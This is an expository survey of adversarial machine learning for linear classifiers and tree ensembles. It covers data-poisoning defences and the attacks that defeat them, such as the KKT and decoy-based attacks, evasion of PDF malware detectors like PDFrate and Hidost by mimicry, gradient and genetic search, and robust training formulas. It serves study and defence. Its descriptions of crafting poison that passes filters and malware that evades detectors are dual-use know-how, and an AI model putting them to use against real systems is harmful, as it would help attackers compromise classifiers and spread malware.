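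An owner with a small amount of trustworthy data can prevent a poisoner from altering the filter by computing it from that data alone. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses sphere and slab filters computed this way for a classifier that learns from a stream of examples. Under certain conditions, a poisoner who knows the filter still cannot produce the classifier they want, however many poisoned examples they add. The trusted data must be representative, or the filter will also remove genuine examples.

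Calculating $U$ also requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

### Poisoned examples that pass the filters

A year later, the same three researchers designed attacks that get past a wider range of filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, considered five:

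| Filter | Examples it removes |
|---|---|
| L2 (the sphere rule) | those far from their class centroid |
| Slab | those far from their centroid along the line between the centroids |
| Loss | those that a classifier trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | those outside the few directions that explain most of the variation in the data |
| Nearest neighbours | those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

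The owner computes one of these from the clean and poisoned data together and removes the worst-scoring 5% of each class. The attacker doesn't know which filter the owner will use, so the attack has to work against all of them.

Clustering the poison defeats several of the filters. Near-identical examples give one another the close neighbours that an isolated odd example lacks. A cluster also influences the SVD directions more than scattered points would, and training fits the classifier more closely to it, which lowers the loss on the poisoned examples. Clustering need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that copies of just two examples, one in each class, can produce any SVM or logistic regression that the same amount of scattered poison could produce. The proof assumes that the filter stays fixed and that the region it permits for each class is convex. The attacker can add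 a little random noise to each copy so that deleting exact duplicates doesn't remove them.

An attacker needs a different approach to evade the L2 and slab filters. These filters depend on the centroids, which 3% poisoned data hardly moves, so the attacker can compute the permitted region in advance and keep the poisoned examples inside it.

The loss filter is the hardest for the attacker to plan for, because it depends on the classifier that the poison is meant to change. The attacker therefore first chooses a bad classifier for the owner to learn, called the decoy. Training on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of test examples produces a suitable decoy. The attacker then requires the poisoned examples to have a low loss under the decoy. If the attack works, the owner's classifier will be similar to the decoy, so the poisoned examples will have a low loss under it too.

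The decoy also removes the need to solve the two-level problem of poisoning. For a linear SVM with weights $\theta$, training stops at the decoy if

$$g + \lambda\theta - \varepsilon_+ x_+ + \varepsilon_- x_- = 0,$$

where $g$ is the average gradient of the hinge loss on the clean data, $\lambda$ sets the regularization, $x_+$ and $x_-$ are the two poisoned examples, and $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$ are the amounts of each. The attacker tries several divisions between $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$. For each one, a standard solver finds the permitted $x_+$ and $x_-$ that bring the left side closest to zero. Koh and colleagues call this the KKT attack, after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for a solution to be optimal.

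They compared this attack with two others. The influence attack follows the gradient of the test loss, like the 2012 attack, but moves the poisoned examples back into the permitted region after each step. The min-max attack uses Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm but also requires the poisoned examples to have a low loss under a decoy model.

Word counts must be whole numbers, so the attacker rounds each feature up or down at random. A value of 0.1 becomes 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The average stays at 0.1, but the average square rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Summed over thousands of words, this increase can push an example outside the sphere, so the attacker allows for the rounding when choosing the example.

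The table gives the errors after adding 3% of poison. Each figure is for whichever filter worked best against the attack.

| Attack | Enron | IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

On the Enron dataset, the best attack caused an error eight times the 3% minimum that Kearns and Li's theorem implies. Without the decoy, the min-max attack caused an error of only 10% against the loss filter, so testing a defence with an attack designed without considering the filters can make the defence look better than it is.

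These attacks are consistent with the earlier certificates. The influence attack had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7 and raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8%. The higher figure for IMDB reflects weaker filtering as well as a better attack. The 2018 filters removed only 5% of each class, while the 2017 paper illustrates thresholds that exclude 30%.

Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test set and the learning algorithm. When the owner switched from the hinge loss to the logistic loss, or stopped training early, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter significantly reduced the damage. Stronger regularization made the attacks more damaging under the L2 filter, although it might be expected to limit the influence of single examples. A classifier with small weights cannot fit both the poison and the clean data well, so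 it makes more mistakes on the clean data.

### Robust logistic regression

Instead of filtering before ordinary training, an owner can use a learning algorithm that limits the influence of outliers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Logistic Regression and Classification*, designed one called RoLR. It first discards examples whose feature vectors are longer than a threshold. Of the $n + n_1$ examples, at most $n_1$ are outliers, and RoLR looks for the weights $\beta$, with length at most 1, that maximize

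$$\text{the sum of the } n \text{ smallest values of } y_i\,(\beta\cdot x_i).$$

These values are the signed scores. If RoLR added up all of them, an attacker could insert one enormous example and give a high total to any $\beta$ that fits it. For example, if four examples have the values 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 40, their total is 40.6, almost all of it from one example. If RoLR allows for one outlier, it adds up only the three smallest values and gets 0.6. The problem reduces to a linear program with one extra constraint, which a computer can solve efficiently.

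Feng and colleagues proved that with plenty of data and no noise, the distance between the learned weights and the true ones is at most about $3.54\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the number of outliers divided by the number of genuine examples. Both weight vectors have length 1, so they can never be more than 2 apart, and the bound rules nothing out once $\lambda$ reaches 0.56, when outliers make up 36% of all the data. The bound is already weak with one outlier for every ten genuine examples, where it allows a distance of 0.35, or an angle of about 20 degrees. If the features spread evenly in all directions, a classifier at that angle would disagree with the true one on about 11% of inputs.

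The proof assumes that the owner knows an upper bound on the number of outliers, that the genuine labels follow a logistic model, and that the genuine features average zero and have few extreme values. Word counts, most of which are zero, fit the assumption about features poorly.

The paper's simulations also favoured the defence. Feng and colleagues generated 1,000 genuine examples from a normal distribution and added up to 1,200 outliers with features between −10 and 10 and labels opposite to those given by the true rule. These outliers are typically nearly six times as long as the genuine examples, so a simple length check could remove many of them. The attacks of Koh and colleagues keep their examples within normal limits, so RoLR's discarding step would be less useful against them.

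### Filtering by gradients

In *Sever* (2018), Diakonikolas and colleagues look for training examples with unusual loss gradients instead of unusual features. The model's owner trains a classifier and computes each example's gradient, which describes how that example would change the classifier's weights. The owner then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples with the most extreme gradients in that direction, trains again and repeats the process.

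A small group of examples can have a large effect only if its gradients are large and point the same way. For 1% of the examples to shift the average gradient by 0.1, their own gradients must average about 10 in that direction. This adds about $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$ to the gradients' variance in that direction, which makes the direction stand out. Clustering the poison in two places defeats the nearest-neighbour filter but doesn't hide this variance.

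Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that *Sever* withstands outliers if extreme values are rare enough in the genuine data (the data are not too heavy-tailed). On the Enron emails with 1% outliers, the classifier had an error of 7.3% with *Sever* and between 13.4% and 20.5% with other outlier filters. *Sever* prevented more than half of the increase in error, but the error was still more than double the 3% measured without outliers. The method also has to retrain the classifier several times and can remove unusual but genuine examples.

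### Defences against flipped labels

An attacker who can change only labels has fewer options, and the owner can check the labels against the unaltered features. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), Paudice and colleagues compare each training example with its $k$ nearest neighbours. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a chosen threshold between 50% and 100%, the example gets that label. With ten neighbours and a threshold of 80%, the method relabels an email from legitimate to spam if at least eight of its neighbours are labelled spam.

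The method relies on harmful flips being far from the decision boundary, surrounded by correctly labelled examples of the same class. This is a reasonable assumption for attacks such as ALFA, which starts with the examples furthest from the boundary. It fails where the attacker has flipped most of the labels in a neighbourhood, because the remaining correct labels look wrong and the method changes them too. Xiao and colleagues' 2015 attack, which builds clusters of flips, might exploit this. Genuine examples near the boundary can also have neighbours from the other class, so the method may relabel them wrongly, although Paudice and colleagues expected relabelling to do little harm on clean data.

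Relabelling does not guarantee robustness to label flips. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) provides a guarantee by adding random label flips. In principle, the owner flips each training label with probability $q$, trains a classifier, records its answer for one input, repeats this many times, and takes the majority vote as the final answer. If an attacker had flipped a few labels beforehand, the randomly altered training sets would be statistically almost the same, so the attacker could not overturn a large majority.

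The exact number of flips follows from comparing the two distributions of training sets by relative entropy, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. If a share $p$ of the vote supports the answer, it cannot change as long as the attacker flips at most

$$r = \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

labels. With $q = 0.4$ and 99% of the vote, the answer is safe against 19 flips. With $q = 0.1$ and the same majority, $r$ is 0.9 and the owner cannot rule out that even a single flip would change the answer. More noise therefore gives a stronger guarantee for the same majority, but each classifier learns from worse labels, so such majorities become rarer. For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate a bound on the vote directly, which saves the owner from training thousands of models.

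This certificate needs no assumption about the distribution of the data, and it applies to each prediction separately. It does not cover attackers who change features or add new examples. Bagging defences, which take a vote among classifiers trained on random samples of the data, can cover those attacks too.

### Why some datasets resist poisoning

The same poisoning attacks that badly damaged a spam filter hardly affected a classifier of handwritten digits. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed that on some datasets linear classifiers resist the best known attacks without any defence. They worked out the optimal attack for data from normal distributions and proved that a linear classifier can resist poisoning if the classes are well separated, each class varies little, and the attacker must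 choose poisoned examples from a small set.

The midpoint classifier, which places its threshold halfway between the class means, shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose it is trained on 100 examples per class, with one feature that has a standard deviation of 1. The attacker adds six examples, equal to 3% of the clean data, each with a negative label and the highest permitted feature value.

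| Class means | Permitted values | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | −5 to 5 | 15.9% | 16.2% |
| −1 and 1 | −50 to 50 | 15.9% | 33.9% |
| −3 and 3 | −5 to 5 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| −3 and 3 | −50 to 50 | 0.1% | 3.3% |

With a wide range of permitted values, the attacker moves the threshold by about 1.5 whether the mean of the positive class is 1 or 3. That puts most of the class on the wrong side if the mean is 1, but only a small part of it if the mean is 3.

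Suya and colleagues found that two conditions, well-separated classes and a small set of permitted poisoning points, largely explain why the best attacks fail on some benchmark datasets and succeed on others. MNIST-1-7 meets both, since an SVM gets only 0.7% of clean test images wrong and every pixel has to be between 0 and 1. IMDB meets neither. High clean accuracy alone doesn't make a dataset hard to poison. An SVM has an error of only 2.9% on Enron, but the attacker can choose among thousands of words and use each as often as the filter allows. An owner can't usually change how well the classes separate, but can shrink the permitted set by limiting word counts or rejecting extreme values.

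*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flips 5%, 10% and 20% of labels at random to compare logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest. The results for ALFA showed that random flips are a poor stand-in for a deliberate attack, so a classifier that passes such a test may still be easy to poison. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) studies a stronger attacker and reformulates the attacker's two-level optimization problem to make it easier to compute. Its tests add 5% to 20% poison to datasets for spam filtering, breast cancer diagnosis and the detection of counterfeit banknotes.

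A limit on the average error doesn't protect any particular input from a targeted attack. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies this problem for linear classifiers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims at certificates that are both sound and complete for ordinary training procedures. A certification method is sound if every classifier it certifies is safe from attack, and complete if it certifies every safe classifier. Steinhardt and colleagues' approximate limits have neither property. But mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can take exponentially long to solve, so exact certificates may be practical only for small models and datasets.

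## PDF malware detectors evaded at test time: an SVM and a random forest

Attackers can evade a classifier even if it was trained on clean data. After spam filters, detectors of malicious PDFs became a standard test case for evasion. A malicious PDF looks like an ordinary document but runs the attacker's code when the victim opens it.

A PDF file consists of linked objects such as pages, fonts, images and scripts. Some detectors use counts as features, such as the number of fonts. Others record which structural paths (routes through the tree of objects) occur. An attacker can usually add objects without affecting how the document works, but removing them may corrupt it. The altered file must also remain malicious. These constraints make PDF files a more realistic test than images, whose pixels an attacker can set to any value. Researchers could also easily test attacks on PDFrate, an online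 detector that accepted files from anyone and returned a score.

### Following an SVM's gradient

Earlier work on evasion covered linear classifiers and those in which one class occupies a convex region. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, introduced a method for any classifier whose score has a gradient. Starting from a malicious file $x_0$, the attacker solves

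$$\min_x \; f(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d(x,\,x_i)/h} \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}, \;\; x \ge x_0.$$

A positive score $f(x)$ means malicious. The sum runs over $n$ benign files $x_i$ that the attacker has collected. Each term is 1 if $x$ is identical to the benign file and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by $h$. The attacker therefore looks for a file that has a low score and also resembles known benign files, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the resemblance. The features are keyword counts and $d$ is the $L_1$ distance, so $d_{\max}$ is the maximum number of keywords the attacker may add. The last condition prevents the attacker from removing any keywords.

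The attacker computes the gradient of this objective, takes a small step in the direction that lowers it, and moves back to the edge of the permitted region if the step went outside. The search ends when a step barely improves the objective. Because counts must be whole numbers, the attacker picks the permitted change that best matches the gradient.

The benign files matter because following the score alone can fail to get the attacker to a file the classifier accepts. Suppose an SVM with an RBF kernel has one feature and the score $f(x) = 0.2 - e^{-(x-3)^2}$. It accepts values within about 1.27 of 3 and flags everything else. At a malicious value of 0, a step of 0.1 towards 3 lowers the score by only 0.0001, so the search may stop immediately. With one known benign file at 3, $h = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, the added term is about a hundred times steeper than the score at that point, so the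 attacker keeps increasing the value until it passes 1.73 and the SVM accepts it.

Making a malicious file resemble benign ones also helps an attacker who has only a surrogate classifier, because the surrogate and the real classifier are most likely to agree where there are plenty of training examples. But it lowers the score less directly, so it can require more changes to the file.

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the effect on a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the added term, the attack changed a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7, although it hardly looked like a 7. With the term, the image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

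The PDF experiments used 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public collection, and 500 benign files from the web. Each of five splits divided the files into training and test sets of 500, and each training set yielded about 100 keywords. Each detector was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of benign files. The experiments then measured how much malware it missed as the attacker added up to 50 keywords.

Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM, whatever the value of its constant $C$. As with the linear spam filters, the attacker adds the keyword that lowers the score most until it reaches the maximum count, then moves to the next. SVMs with an RBF kernel withstood more changes. The added term made attacks on the linear SVM less successful because they took a less direct route, but it made attacks on one of the RBF SVMs succeed significantly more often.

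An attacker with only 100 files and the detector's classifications of them did nearly as well as one with complete knowledge of the detector. However, the files came from the same collection as the detector's training data, which made them unusually suitable for training the attacker's surrogate model.

### PDFrate and what the attacker knows

PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 trees. Its 202 features include counts of objects, their positions in the file, and metadata such as the length of the author's name. Its public model was trained on 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious Contagio files. Training considered 43 randomly chosen features at each split. The score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that PDFrate has 99% accuracy and a 0.2% false positive rate on the Contagio files.

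Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked the live PDFrate website. PDFrate's designers had documented 135 of its features, and the attackers could change 68 of them, though they could only increase 33 of those. They started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training set, and PDFrate gave all but three of them a score of 100%. They varied whether the attacker also knew the training data, the type of classifier, or both. An attacker without the training data used substitute files from other sources.

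Šrndić and Laskov tried two attacks. In the mimicry attack, the attacker gives a malicious file as many of a benign file's feature values as possible. The attacker does this for each of 30 benign files, tests the results on a local classifier and submits only the best one. The second attack was the gradient method of Biggio and colleagues. A random forest has no gradient, so Šrndić and Laskov ran this attack on an SVM as a surrogate. Exact methods for attacking forests came later.

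When the attacker knew only the features, mimicry reduced the median score to about 42%, and the gradient attack reduced it to about 33%. Mimicry reduced it to 37% when the attacker also knew that PDFrate was a random forest, and to 28% when the attacker had the training data as well. The gradient attack reduced it to 29% when the attacker had the training data. With a PDFrate threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed in every case except mimicry by an attacker who knew only the features.

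Extra knowledge thus helped much less than knowing the features did, but it let the attacker predict PDFrate's scores. A local forest trained on substitute files gave the mimicry files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. A local forest trained on the Contagio files came within one percentage point of PDFrate. An SVM trained on the substitute files classified only 61% of the Contagio files correctly, which suggests that the 100-file surrogates of the 2013 experiments would do worse with data from elsewhere.

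PDFrate's designers had proposed adding simulated attacks to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this protects the forest against the simulated attack, but the same forest's accuracy fell below 10% against their own mimicry attack. Training on examples of the mimicry attack restored its accuracy, but this helps only a defender who can predict what attackers will do.

### From feature vectors to working files

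Biggio and colleagues altered lists of keyword counts without building the corresponding files, though they considered building them straightforward for such features. PDFrate's features are harder to control because they affect one another. For example, a longer author name makes the file larger, which changes the relative positions of other objects.

In one of Šrndić and Laskov's examples, the gradient attack produced a feature vector with 169 data streams and an impossible file size of −426,760 bytes. The file they built had 85 streams and 26,782 bytes. They computed the whole vector first, then built a file that matched it as closely as they could, hoping the remaining differences wouldn't matter. The scores show that this was often good enough.

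The attack inserted decoy content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts, because PDFrate searches the file for patterns of text instead of interpreting it as a reader does. Tests with an analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. The attack depends on this weakness in feature extraction and would fail against a detector that read files properly.

Testing an attack only on feature vectors can overstate its danger. PDFrate's designers simulated an attack that gives the most important features random values typical of benign files. When Šrndić and Laskov applied this attack to feature vectors, it severely reduced accuracy. But it was ineffective when they built the actual PDF files, partly because changing several features at once had unintended effects on others.

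Such a test can also understate the danger. Šrndić and Laskov had earlier designed Hidost, an SVM with an RBF kernel and 6,087 features, each recording whether a particular structural path occurs in a file. Under the strongest mimicry attack they could think of, Hidost missed 30 malicious files out of 5,000, up from 28. But they had assumed that attackers could only add features, and had tested feature vectors instead of files.

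### A genetic search that needs only scores

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, avoided the translation problem by altering files directly. Their attacker doesn't know the detector's features in detail but can submit any number of files and see the exact scores. The method is a genetic search, which makes random changes and keeps the most promising results:

1. Create 48 variants of a malicious file by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing objects. New objects come from three benign files.
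2. Open each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to check that it still behaves maliciously.
3. Get the detector's score for each variant, and stop if a working one passes as benign.
4. Otherwise, keep the working variants with the best scores, replace broken ones with the original file or an earlier good variant, and change them again. Give up after 20 generations.

PDFrate gives each variant $x$ a score $s(x)$. The fitness of a working variant is $0.5 - s(x)$, so the search succeeds when the fitness is positive. Broken variants get the lowest possible fitness. The search also saves sequences of changes that worked and tries them on later files.

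The sandbox is the slowest part but also the most important, because a faster analysis service can detect malicious code in a file without showing that the code still runs, and many random changes stop it from running. Xu and colleagues compared the web addresses and hosts that each variant tried to contact with those the original tried to contact.

The experiment used 500 of 10,980 Contagio files, chosen because they showed network activity in the sandbox and both PDFrate and Hidost detected them. Most of the excluded files didn't produce the required activity in that particular sandbox, which wouldn't be a problem for malware writers. The selection also revealed a weakness in Hidost, which detected only 502 of the 1,384 files that had passed the earlier checks, even before any attempt at evasion. PDFrate detected 1,378 of them.

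For each of the 500 files, the search found a working variant that evaded PDFrate and one that evaded Hidost. On one desktop computer, it took about 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost. Xu and colleagues ran both detectors locally, using an open-source copy of PDFrate with the 135 documented features.

| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | random forest | SVM with RBF kernel |
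| Features | counts, positions, metadata | structural paths |
| Malicious files with an evasive variant | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Evasive variants found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Files whose variants also evaded the other detector | 2 | 388 |

Hidost's resistance to simulated mimicry was therefore a poor predictor of its security. Allowing deletions explains only part of the difference, since 761 of the variants that evaded Hidost had only added features. The last row shows that changing a file's structure to evade Hidost usually changes the counts and positions that PDFrate uses, but changes made to evade PDFrate rarely affect the structure that Hidost uses.

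A single insertion of page content was enough for 155 files to evade PDFrate. Adding pages from a benign document lowered one file's score from 0.998 to 0.43. The number of fonts, which rose from 0 to 70, had the largest effect. Most malware in the training data contained no fonts because malware writers hadn't included any text, so the forest had learned to associate fonts with harmless files. But an attacker can easily add fonts to malware.

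Xu and colleagues suggested that a detector's owner could make the search harder by hiding the scores or adding noise to them. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes an attack that uses only yes-or-no answers. The attack counts how many random changes it takes to alter the detector's decision and how many to destroy the file's malicious behaviour, and uses these counts in place of scores. It also evaded both detectors for all 500 files. Hiding the scores therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can submit enough files.

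### Disagreement among the trees as a warning

PDFrate's designers, Smutz and Stavrou (2016), replied in *When a Tree Falls* that most evasive files don't get a score typical of a benign document. The trees agree about files that resemble the training data, but often disagree about unfamiliar ones. Smutz and Stavrou measure agreement as

$$A = 2\,|v - 0.5|,$$

where $v$ is the share of trees voting "malicious". If $A$ is below 50%, which means that $v$ is between 25% and 75%, the detector answers "uncertain" and passes the file on for closer inspection.

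They repeated Šrndić and Laskov's attacks on the website and applied this rule to the scores. They also tested files from Maiorca and colleagues, who had hidden malicious content in benign documents and otherwise changed them as little as possible. Each row of the table covers 100 malicious files, except the last, which gives the range for three sets of 100.

| Attack | Benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
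|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Mimicry, features known | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Mimicry, features and classifier type known | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Mimicry, features and training data known | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Mimicry, all three known | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Gradient attack, features known | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Gradient attack, features and training data known | 4 | 95 | 1 |
| Malicious content hidden in benign files | 30–93 | 7–70 | 0 |

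The rule exposed most of the files that Šrndić and Laskov's methods produced. It did much worse on 300 files with hidden content, two thirds of which passed as benign. A PDFrate model trained on over 100,000 files from a university accepted none of the files in two of the three sets, but 81 of 100 in the third. In that set, the malicious part was inside compressed data that the website didn't unpack, so it didn't affect the features and couldn't make the trees disagree. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden document, both models easily recognized it.

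The rule also marks some harmless files as uncertain. In a sample of 100,000 documents from a real network, the Contagio model marked 1,611 benign files (1.6%) as uncertain, and the university model marked about 0.5%. The Contagio model marked only 19 malicious files as uncertain, so a person who checked all its uncertain files would have found malware in about one in 86. After Smutz and Stavrou retrained the model with 200 more correctly labelled files that had received an uncertain or malicious result, the number of uncertain benign files fell to 209.

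Owners can choose a wider band, but then they have more files to check. When an attacker without the university model's training data used mimicry against it, 7% of the attack files passed with the usual band. With a band from 10% to 90%, none passed, but the share of benign files classed as uncertain rose from 0.46% to 1.27%.

These tests don't show how well the rule would withstand an attacker who tries to defeat it. Xu and colleagues' search stops as soon as a score falls below 0.5, so it can end on files that the rule would count as uncertain, such as their example with a score of 0.43. An attacker could continue the search until the score fell below 0.25. This would probably take longer and might fail for some files, but their experiments don't establish how many. The mimicry attack with full knowledge already got a third of its files below 0.25.

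Smutz and Stavrou also tried to get the same kind of warning from SVMs. They trained 100 SVMs, each on a random selection of the features, and counted their votes. When each SVM used 10% of the features, the ensemble marked 99 of 100 files from one version of the gradient attack as uncertain or malicious, and 92 of 100 from the other. When each used 12.5%, the numbers fell to 5 and 1, so the defence needs careful tuning. An ensemble in which each SVM was trained on all the features and a random part of the data caught none of the attack files.

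Smutz and Stavrou argue that the gradient attack is infeasible against such an ensemble because the ensemble has no single predictable boundary. But the attack files in their test had been designed to evade one SVM. An attacker who knew about the ensemble could add its members' scores, which have gradients, and follow the gradient of the sum.

An "uncertain" verdict may be more useful as a warning of new malware whose authors aren't targeting the detector. Smutz and Stavrou built a random forest for Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, and tested it on malware families absent from the training data. On average, it marked 83% of a family as uncertain or malicious, while Drebin's linear SVM detected 51%. The comparison favours the forest because it also marked nearly 5% of benign apps as uncertain or malicious, while the SVM had a false-positive rate of 1%. Devos, Perini and colleagues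 (2023) later studied how to detect evasion in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*.

### Features that are harder to manipulate

Disagreement among trees can reveal a suspicious file only if the features reflect its malicious content. Xu and colleagues concluded that PDFrate and Hidost rely on superficial differences between the malware and the benign files in their training data. They recommended using a deeper analysis of what a file does to obtain features that an attacker could not easily change without losing the malicious behaviour.

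*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) examines a similar idea. Conserved features are those that an attacker must leave intact for the malware to work, and a realizable attack is one that produces an actual file. The study's targets include the original Hidost, a revised version with 961 features, and two versions of PDFrate, one of which uses binary features instead of numerical ones. If a binary feature records whether a file contains fonts, adding 70 fonts can only change it from 0 to 1, just as adding one would. Evans (2016) lists the revised Hidost as a random forest, while the 2013 original was an SVM.

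The choice of features also determines whether a defender can prove that a detector is robust, because such proofs usually assume a limit on how far the attacker can move the features. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* points out that inserting pages from a benign document can raise PDFrate's page count to the feature's maximum value and change many other counts. Limiting the number of changes to the file therefore doesn't usefully limit the changes to the features, which makes PDFrate's features unsuitable for training a detector with provable robustness.

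## Securing logistic regression and SVMs against altered inputs

Features that are hard to manipulate would protect a classifier best, but its owner can't always find them. The owner can also train the classifier so that an attacker has to alter more of the input to get the same effect. This is unusually easy for logistic regression and linear SVMs, because a short formula gives the exact effect of the worst alteration within a set limit.

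### The worst change to a linear score

Suppose the attacker can add any vector $\delta$ to the input, as long as its size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is at most $\varepsilon$. For a linear score, the signed score becomes

$$y f(x+\delta) = y f(x) + y\, w\cdot\delta.$$

The attacker wants the last term to be as negative as possible. The largest value that $w\cdot\delta$ can take when $\delta$ has size 1 is called the dual norm of the weights, $\lVert w\rVert_*$. The attacker can always reverse the direction of $\delta$, so the lowest signed score within the budget is

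$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta) = y f(x) - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*.$$

The dual norm depends on how the budget measures distance. With an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker can change every feature by $\varepsilon$ and moves each one against the sign of its weight, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. With an $L_2$ budget, the best direction is along $w$, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of $w$. With an $L_1$ budget, the attacker puts the whole change into the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that absolute weight.

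The table works this out for weights of (3, 4), a budget of 0.1 and a positive example with a signed score of 0.6.

| Budget | Worst change | Dual norm | Score lost | New signed score | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| $L_\infty$ | (−0.1, −0.1) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| $L_2$ | (−0.06, −0.08) | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
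| $L_1$ | (0, −0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

Only the $L_\infty$ attacker gets the example misclassified. Dividing the signed score by the dual norm of the weights gives how far each attacker must move the example to reach the boundary: 0.086, 0.12 and 0.15.

The hinge loss and the logistic loss both rise as the signed score falls, so the same change is the worst one for both. To train for the worst case, the owner replaces the two losses with

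$$\max\big(0,\;1 - y f(x) + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\big(1 + e^{-y f(x) + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*}\big).$$

The owner doesn't have to generate any adversarial examples, and the training problem stays convex.

The formula assumes that every feature can move in either direction and take any value. If a feature only records whether a word is present, the attacker can change it in one direction at most. The formula then overstates the damage, and the owner accepts the drawbacks of protection against changes that nobody can make.

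### What ordinary regularization already does

The new term $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ resembles a regularization penalty but is inside the loss, so it adds nothing for an example whose signed score is large enough to keep its hinge loss at zero. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) shows that, for a different attacker, the penalty moves outside the loss and worst-case training becomes ordinary regularized training.

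Their attacker has one budget $c$ for the whole training set and can divide it among the examples in any way. If no hyperplane separates the two classes, then for every linear classifier

$$\max_{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le c}\;\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i+\delta_i)\big) = c\lVert w\rVert_* + \sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big).$$

Moving an example by a distance $r$ raises its hinge loss by at most $r\lVert w\rVert_*$, so the whole budget can raise the total loss by at most $c\lVert w\rVert_*$. Because the classes cannot be separated, every classifier gets at least one training example wrong, and the attacker can raise the loss by this full amount by using the entire budget on that example. If every example were beyond the margin, the attacker would have to use some of the budget before the hinge loss began to rise, and the right-hand side would only be an upper bound.

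For logistic regression, $c\lVert w\rVert_*$ is also only an upper limit on how much an attacker can raise the loss. The attacker never reaches this limit because the logistic loss rises by less than 1 for each unit of signed score lost, even on badly misclassified examples.

The standard SVM penalizes $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ instead of $\lVert w\rVert$, but Xu, Caramanis and Mannor point out that the two problems have the same solutions once the constants are adjusted. Comparing the gradients shows that an SVM trained with constant $C$ and ending with weights $w$ is protected against a shared budget of $c = \lVert w\rVert/C$. With $C = 1$ and weights of (3, 4), the budget is 5, or 0.0005 per example when spread evenly over 10,000 training examples.

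That is very little protection against evasion. A spammer can use the full budget on every email, and a budget of 0.1 per email would add up to 1,000 over the same 10,000 examples. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor consider this model of an attacker too pessimistic because they mainly have noise in mind. Noise rarely pushes every example in the worst direction at once, but an evader does. The theorem shows that ordinary regularization is a form of robust training, but it doesn't show that an ordinary SVM is secure.

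With an RBF kernel, the budget applies in the larger space that the kernel represents. The training examples are always separable there, so the penalty is again only an upper limit. A change of length $d$ to the original features moves the input by $\sqrt{2-2e^{-\gamma d^2}}$ in the larger space. This distance is small when $d$ is small and never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$. Limiting the weights in the larger space therefore limits how fast the score can change in the original one.

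### Choosing between L1 and L2 penalties

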